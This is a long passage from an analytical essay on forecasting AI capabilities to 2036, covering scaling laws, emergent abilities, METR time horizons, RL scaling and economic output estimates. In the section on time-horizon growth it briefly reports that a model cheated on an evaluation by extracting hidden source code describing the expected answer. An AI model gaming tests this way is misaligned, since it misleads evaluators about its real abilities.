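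A future design could improve the slope again, but slower growth in compute would make it harder to find, because researchers need large experiments to tell which ideas work. An invention that helps only large models may look worthless in a small experiment. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas also look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. AI systems that do research might still reduce the number of failed attempts.

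For the most capable models, efficiency gains of 3 to 6 times a year seem a reasonable central range while training compute keeps growing at its recent pace. Gains of 10 times a year are possible if post-training keeps producing improvements as large as those from the first reasoning models. MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times should not go into a forecast for these models, because it measures how little compute others need to catch up. Once spending levels off and only better hardware adds compute, about 2 times a year seems more likely. Developers could still improve their data and post-training, but they would gain less from scale and have less compute for experiments.

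## Converting computing power into test scores

Researchers can forecast a model's loss from its training compute, but few people care about the loss itself, and forecasts of test scores have been much less reliable.

### From compute to loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

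L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the data. The second and third terms add up to the *reducible loss*, which developers can lower by using more compute.

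The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the exponents too much. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

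Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. As the compute budget grows, the developer gets the lowest loss by increasing N and D at nearly the same rate. The reducible loss then falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is training compute and α and β are the fitted exponents for N and D. With the corrected constants, the exponent on C is −0.178, so 100 times more compute leaves 44% of the reducible loss. With the original constants, 100 times more compute would leave 49%.

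Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla and to larger training runs. The last column is e^(−L), the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
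|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.157 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 100 times more | 0.069 | 1.886 | 15.2% |
| 10,000 times more | 0.030 | 1.848 | 15.8% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.817 | 16.2% |

A model's loss doesn't show which tasks the model can do, because it is an average over all kinds of text and can hide the changes that matter most. Suppose one token in 10,000 decides whether a proof is valid, and a larger model gives the right token a probability of 90% instead of 1%. The larger model usually succeeds where the smaller one usually failed, but this improvement lowers the average loss by only ln(90) ÷ 10,000, or 0.00045. Training Chinchilla with 100 times more compute would lower its loss by about 200 times that amount.

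The formula also becomes less reliable far from the data. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, which is as large as the reducible loss that remains after a 10,000-fold increase. In *Skaling* (2026), the formula fitted one collection of training runs almost perfectly (R² = 0.995), but its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside it.

### From loss to scores

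*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual method, which has two steps. Researchers first fit the loss as a function of compute, then fit the test score as a function of the loss. Other researchers skip the loss and fit scores directly to compute. Either way, the curve is often S-shaped because scores have a floor and a ceiling. On a four-option multiple-choice test, the floor is the 25% expected from random guessing, and the ceiling is 100%, or a little less if some answers in the key are wrong.

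For such a test, a simple curve is

score = 25% + 75% × σ(s × (log₁₀ C − m))

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, m sets the amount of compute at which the score is halfway up, and s sets how steeply the score rises. The table compares two invented tests. Test 1 has a steep curve (s = 3) with its midpoint at 10^26 FLOP, and test 2 has a shallower curve (s = 1.5) with its midpoint at 10^28 FLOP.

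| Training compute (FLOP) | Score on test 1 | Score on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10^24 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 10^25 | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| 10^26 | 62.5% | 28.6% |
| 10^27 | 96.4% | 38.7% |
| 10^28 | 99.8% | 62.5% |

A forecaster who only had scores from models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP could not tell the two tests apart. Even at 10^25 FLOP, the scores differ by only 2.8 points, and chance alone typically moves a score on a 400-question test by about 2 points. But models need 100 times as much compute to reach 62.5% on test 2 as on test 1. If training compute grows fivefold a year, confusing the two curves makes the forecast wrong by about three years. If compute grows only through better hardware, by a factor of 1.49 a year, the error is almost twelve years, which is longer than the ten-year forecast itself.

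Real scores close to zero can be just as hard to extrapolate. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a benchmark on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. With model size on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the first two scores would have given 32% for the largest model, and a logistic curve would have given 99%.

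### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose sharply. They called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models, for example, began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, models needed 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP to do much better than guessing.

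Test scores that have stayed flat as computing power grew can still rise later. On Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much compute and no major change in design.

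The best-known reply came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They argued that the sudden jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and a correct answer needs L tokens in a row, then

accuracy ≈ *p*^L

If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors on different tokens are independent, it gets a whole five-token answer right with probability *p*⁵. The independence assumption is only roughly true. Under it, raising *p* from 50% to 70% lifts accuracy from 3% to 17%, and raising *p* from 70% to 90% lifts accuracy to 59%. A steady improvement in *p* therefore looks like a sudden jump in accuracy.

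"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, result from how tests are scored. When GPT-3 models doing arithmetic were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of by whether the whole answer was right, performance improved smoothly with size. A larger set of test questions showed that even the small models scored slightly above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

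This explains many of the jumps, but a forecaster still has to predict them. Someone who asks for a sum needs every digit right, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. The formula helps if small models already make measurable progress on each token, because the forecaster can then extrapolate *p* and calculate the accuracy. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models while the scores stayed flat, but this didn't let them predict when the scores would rise. They also pointed out that sudden jumps occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

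Multiple-choice tests have a different problem because scoring the answers weakens the correlation with compute. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They first measured the probability a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation with compute of more than 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they counted only the probability given to the listed options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. It fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

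To predict a multiple-choice score, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale, as well as that of the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, and a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model is twice as likely to write the correct answer, but it gets the question wrong because the test takes the most probable option as its answer. The Brier score, a smooth measure that gives partial credit, had removed some of the jumps in the 2023 study, but it was hardly any easier to predict than the probabilities it was calculated from.

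### How often scores follow a predictable curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common such irregularities are, using 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped, varied too much to predict, showed no trend, or fell as models improved.

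The details of an experiment can change the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues also compared models trained on two collections of text. Changing the text used to measure loss changed which collection seemed to give better scores for the same loss. A forecaster therefore can't apply a curve from one developer's models to another's without checking it first.

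The figure of 39% probably doesn't carry over to frontier models. One study found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models, none above 1 billion parameters, were too similar in loss to reveal one. Another study, with a wider range of models, did find a trend. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may make scores more predictable.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) concludes that a simple formula can predict benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), logistic curves predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.56 percentage points. A neural network that learned from the earlier progress of many models, without assuming a particular curve, reduced the error to 1.99 points. But the same paper reports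 that accuracy on some tasks levels off or falls with scale.

These findings are compatible, because a forecasting method can have a small average error and still fail in ways that matter for a long forecast. If scores on a task stay at their floor for the whole test period, a forecast of no change has almost no error, but it misses any later jump.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. The paper also cites evidence that training models on the tested tasks makes their scores look more predictable, so a smooth curve of scores against compute may partly reflect that training.

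### Predictions that worked

The best-known success is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's results before it had finished training the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two tests. In the first, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after training began, by fitting the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

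The second test predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. This time the smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted the formula

−mean(log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are positive constants. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. According to OpenAI, four of the other groups came out almost as well, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The company gives no numerical error for any group.

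The excluded problems matter more for a long forecast than the missing error figures. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because a pass rate close to zero is very hard to measure. The method can therefore predict how much more reliable a model will become at problems that smaller models occasionally solve, but not when a model will first solve a problem that smaller models never solve.

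The GPT-4 Technical Report describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier OpenAI models got worse as they grew larger but GPT-4 did much better. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

A different approach uses models that already exist. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families. One common factor accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between the models' scores, and three factors accounted for about 97%. In simplified form, with a single factor S, their method is

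S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

σ⁻¹(score) = β × S + α

Here σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the logistic function. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. Within each family, the main factor closely followed the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). The second equation, which converts capability into a score, is the same for every family, so researchers can fit it to many models at once and see the curve's shape in much more detail.

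Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than Llama 2 7B to predict several abilities that others had called emergent. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, fitting the curve only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. They describe this prediction as precise, and they registered their fitted curves so that others could check them against future models.

But they calculated GPT-4's capability from its scores on simpler tests, not from its training compute, which OpenAI had not disclosed. A forecaster in 2026 has no test scores for the models of 2036 and can estimate their capability only with the first equation, which requires assuming how efficiently a model family that doesn't exist yet will use compute. The method is therefore better at predicting scores on a hard test from scores on easy ones than at predicting scores ten years ahead.

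### Reinforcement learning

The curves so far mostly describe pretraining. Developers also spend compute on reinforcement learning during post-training. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve:

r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how quickly the pass rate approaches the ceiling.

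Returns fall quickly after the midpoint, C_mid. If B is 1, a model has made 50% of its total gain at C_mid, 91% with ten times as much compute and 99% with 100 times as much. To keep improving scores, developers have to raise the curve's ceiling.

Reinforcement learning adds to pretraining but doesn't replace it, because its results depend most on the size of the starting model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which used over 400,000 GPU-hours, a much larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match one with 8 billion parameters. Longer answers and larger training batches also raised the best performance that training could reach, although progress was slower at first.

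Khatri and colleagues tested the curve on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. The curve predicts how a model will improve at the kind of work it is trained on, but it may be of little use for predicting performance on unfamiliar work. The researchers fitted it only to data from after about 1,500 GPU-hours, so it leaves out the earliest stage of training.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified case with one training problem, why the pass rate should roughly follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. But the ceiling of the fitted curve may not be the true limit, so a method whose curve seems to level off at 70% may still be able to score higher.

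Developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly at first because it used little of their compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Some of the rapid progress since the first reasoning models may therefore have been a one-time gain from expanding reinforcement learning while it used little compute.

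### Spending more compute on each answer

Extra inference compute can go into longer reasoning or into several attempts at the same problem. Repeated attempts are easier to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on one attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Averaging this over all the questions gives the score for a whole benchmark. Suppose the model has a 50% chance on half of the questions and a 0.1% chance on the rest. It scores 25% with one attempt, 50% with 10, 55% with 100 and 82% with 1,000. The score seems to level off between 10 and 100 attempts, because the model has solved the easy questions and rarely succeeds on the hard ones. In practice, more attempts help only if someone can recognise the correct answer, which software can often do in programming and mathematics.

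The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute to raise test scores. From charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, he estimates that increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold produces about the same gain as increasing inference compute 100-fold. In his view, reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of long reasoning. A developer pays for training once, but long reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

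Epoch AI has replied that the high cost of a given level of performance doesn't last, because later models reach it more cheaply. Gundlach and others measured the price of a given level of performance falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which supports this. If that rate continues, an answer that costs $1,000 at first will cost between $1 and $8 three years later.

But Ord's argument still applies to whatever the best models have only just learned to do, so a forecast with a price limit, such as $50 for a valuation workbook, depends on when a model first manages the task. If a model first does it in 2032 for $1,000, the cost will probably fall to $50 by December 2036, but probably not if the first success comes in mid-2036.

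### How far beyond the data a ten-year forecast reaches

A forecast to 2036 must extend these curves well beyond any existing model. The table compares that distance with the distances in the tests described above. The last row assumes that compute grows fast until 2030, and that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 6 a year until then and by a factor of 2 a year afterwards.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Increase in compute beyond the data |
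|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | The best model size for a given budget | About 190 times, from the largest fixed-budget runs |
| GPT-4, first test | Loss on OpenAI's code | At least 10,000 times |
| GPT-4, second test | Pass rates on selected programming problems | At least 1,000 times |
| December 2036, training compute only | Loss or test scores | 610 to 77,000 times |
| December 2036, effective compute | Loss or test scores | 35 million to 560 million times |

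Some curves cover a wide range without predicting far beyond it. Wei and colleagues cite curves for loss that span more than seven orders of magnitude. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a formula for test scores that holds over three orders of magnitude of training compute. A wide range makes a curve more believable, but fitting known results is easier than correctly predicting unknown ones.

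Most of the projected range for growth in training compute by 2036 is within four orders of magnitude, the span over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's problem-solving performance, but over only three orders of magnitude and only for problems that small models could sometimes solve. In effective compute, the forecast extends about eight orders of magnitude, or twice the span of the loss prediction.

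OpenAI also trained its small models in the same way as GPT-4. But by 2036, developers will have changed their data, model designs and post-training many times. A curve fitted to today's models will hold only if those changes act like extra compute, which is more plausible for an average over many tests than for any single test. If today's models score zero on a task, the curves give some reason to expect that more compute will eventually help, but almost no information about whether it will help by 2036.

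## Converting test scores into real work

An employer can't tell from a model's high score on a science exam how much of a job it can do. The best-known attempt to connect test results with work is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon has no maximum, so a forecaster can extend it for ten years without reaching a ceiling.

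### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

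chance of success = σ(s × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's length, measured by how long it takes a person, and s sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

If a model's 50% horizon is 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 4 hours, its odds of success on a task equal 16 hours divided by the task's length. It would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 1 hour 47 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

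A model with a 16-hour horizon has, on average, an even chance of completing tasks that take people 16 hours. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Asking GPT-5 to try again would therefore not have helped on most of the tasks it failed.

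METR times people who are new to each task, so it compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the project could be much faster.

### How fast the horizon has grown

The original study found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks. With these tasks, the estimated doubling time was about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

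METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its data in March. Using a later version of METR's results, the writer Dror Poleg reports that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 188 days over the whole period, and every 129 days, or about four months, since 2023.

The shorter recent doubling times suggest that progress has sped up, but the latest measurements are the least certain. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and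 estimated how long the others would take.

In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) also found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

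METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a newer set of longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, so errors in them could change the result considerably.

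### Ten more years of doubling

The table extends the horizon from 16 hours in December 2026, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Horizon in December 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 18.6 | About 3,000 working years |
| Four months (later readings) | 30 | About 9 million working years |
| 89 days (since 2024, as measured in January 2026) | 41 | About 18 billion working years |

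Starting from a 40-hour week instead of 16 hours would multiply each result by 2.5, a small change compared with the differences between the rows.

None of these numbers describes an ability that anyone could test, because METR would have to find tasks that take one person thousands of years and then time people doing them. Organisations complete projects that take 3,000 working years, for example with 300 people over ten years, but only by dividing up the work. METR excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A ten-year project is harder to divide, but how long it takes depends on how well people coordinate as well as on how hard the work is.

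The time horizon puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, but Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no one has yet built tests hard enough for the AI systems of 2035.

The trend is more useful for estimating when models will reach task lengths that people can be timed on. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach one working year in about September 2030 if it doubles every 196 days, or April 2029 if it doubles every four months. Even at the slower rate, about six years of the forecast would remain after the horizon passed the longest task METR could realistically time.

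### If computing power grows more slowly

Extending the horizon at its past rate assumes that whatever caused the growth will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what would happen if developers' computing power grew more slowly, for example because spending levelled off. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

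Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The first equation makes the horizon depend on effective compute, which combines C and A. The second describes how quickly efficiency improves. More experimental compute speeds this up, to a degree set by λ. Since β is positive, each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experimental compute than the last. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

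Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the compute a developer spends on research and development. The two equations then combine into

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The growth rates are logarithmic. Because both the horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

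The crucial assumption is that experimental compute, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more hardware. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing at its past rate, growth in the horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, much as Ho and colleagues did with Llama models. They took Llama's horizons from METR's tasks and estimated Qwen's from other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, a single slope fitted the 30 data points fairly well (R² = 0.91), and the fit improved after they adjusted for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data (R² = 0.95). The points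 cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but they come from only two families, and the gains shrink slightly among the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, a model would reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033, rather than the 2029 expected if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the gains from compute also shrink, as results from the largest Llama and Qwen models suggest, the delays would be longer still.

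The projected dates already look too late. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level in August 2025, models would reach a horizon of one working week in about January 2028. If METR's November measurement is right, they reached it more than a year earlier. Horizons have also grown faster since 2024, but the growth of training compute did not speed up at the same time, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that the two growth rates are strictly proportional. The one-time gain from expanding reinforcement learning could explain part of the faster growth.

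The rule still helps in judging the ten-year extrapolation. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so γ × (1 + λ/β) is about 0.885. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the trend they set out to explain. If compute grows only through better hardware, by a factor of 1.49 a year, the horizon doubles about every two years.

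If fast growth in training compute ended between 2028 and 2032, compute would be 610 to 77,000 times larger by December 2036. With the exponent of 0.885 and a starting horizon of 16 hours, that range gives a horizon of about 2 to 170 working years. A slowdown in 2030 gives about 20 working years. The upper end is no easier to test than a horizon of 3,000 years, but the lower end corresponds to a project that one person could finish.

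### Why success on tests exceeds success at work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, and that models do worse when tasks are messy or when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that because of these differences, and a small and unrepresentative sample of people, we can learn almost nothing about automation from the chart. For example, few of the tasks carry heavy penalties for mistakes, and none involves working with others.

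Witkin's objections apply more to the length of the horizons than to how fast they grow. If the people METR timed were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be misleading only if models improved faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones. Reinforcement learning is a reason to expect this, because it works best on tasks where software can check the answer.

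OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the best evidence from real work. It estimates how often coding agents finished the company's own research tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through each month's two figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

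This calculation is rough because the 80% points lie well outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the calculation suggests that models can start completing much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

The type of task affected agents' success more than its length did, so a single average for "research" would obscure real differences. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models.

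*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, compares such company data with popular forecasts. Naam puts the 80% time horizon for real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Forecasts that convert Epoch Capabilities Index scores into time horizons give results 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

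Some of that gap comes from the people used for comparison. Naam notes that an expert in a field might finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. Even if this accounted for a factor of ten, the forecasts would still be three to four times too long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, so forecasters can't correct the error by dividing by a constant.

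Work that requires judgement may lag further behind. For its November update, METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a reliable trend.

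Epoch AI's trial of models on its own work gave a similar result. All six models fell short of its standard for an employee, not only the two that led its capabilities index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### From faster work to more output

A model can make an employee more productive even if it can't replace one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used a single task with an easily measured result, which is the kind of work where AI helps most.

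Faster work on one part of a project doesn't speed up the whole project by the same factor. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Suppose coding takes 36% of the time behind a software release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while testing, review and deciding what to build take as long as before. The total time falls by 23%, so a team can release about 30% more. If coding took no time at all, the team could still release only 56% more. Over ten years, the effect on output therefore depends heavily on whether AI learns to do the remaining 64%.

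In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) sets out the calculation. About 20% of work in the United States, measured by wages, is exposed to automation by language models, and automating it is worth the cost in 23% of cases, which leaves 4.6% of all work. Acemoglu assumes that AI saves 30% of labour costs on these tasks and that labour is about half of their total cost, so AI saves 15% of the total. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives 0.7%.

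Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, considers this a reasonable estimate for better versions of today's language models. But he objects that it leaves out tasks AI can't yet do, which he expects to provide most of the economic gains. He points to a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table didn't include answering questions, programming, mathematics or generating images, so a forecast based on it would have missed most of what AI was used for by 2025.

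The table below shows how much Acemoglu's result depends on his inputs. The first row uses his figures, and the others replace them with invented values. The output gain is 1 ÷ (1 − share of all work × cost saving) − 1.

| Case | Exposed work | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Output gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Automation is more often worthwhile | 20% | 80% | 15% | 2.5% |
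| AI can also do more kinds of work | 60% | 80% | 15% | 8% |
| AI also saves more on each task | 60% | 80% | 50% | 32% |

Letting AI do three times as much of the work isn't enough to produce very rapid growth. The largest increase is in the last row, where AI replaces most of the labour on a task instead of assisting with it. That increase is 32%, which is only about 2.8% a year.

Erdil is probably right that the first row is too low for 2036, because it fixes AI's abilities at roughly their 2024 level. But his examples show that forecasters failed to predict new abilities, not that those abilities quickly raised output. The evidence from software suggests that output can take a long time to rise after new abilities appear, even in the occupation where AI has advanced furthest.

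## Estimating how much computing power a capability needs

Trends in scores and time horizons tell a forecaster little about abilities that current models lack. An alternative is to estimate how much training compute an ability would require, and then work out when a developer could afford that much. The condition is

dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency ≥ requirement

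The forecast compares effective compute with the capability's requirement, which is the number of FLOP needed to train it using methods from the same base year. If the requirement is R times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is log R ÷ log g years. If R is one million, the wait is 6 years when effective compute grows 10 times a year and 12.6 years when it grows 3 times a year.

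When computing power grows quickly, even a large error in the estimated requirement changes the forecast date only a little. If computing power grows tenfold each year, an estimate that is 100 times too high makes the forecast two years late. This is why forecasters have been willing to use very rough estimates, most of them based on the human brain.

### Matching the speed of a brain

In an essay from the late 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take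 10^14 instructions a second. He expected computers of that speed to be cheap enough for robots in the 2020s.

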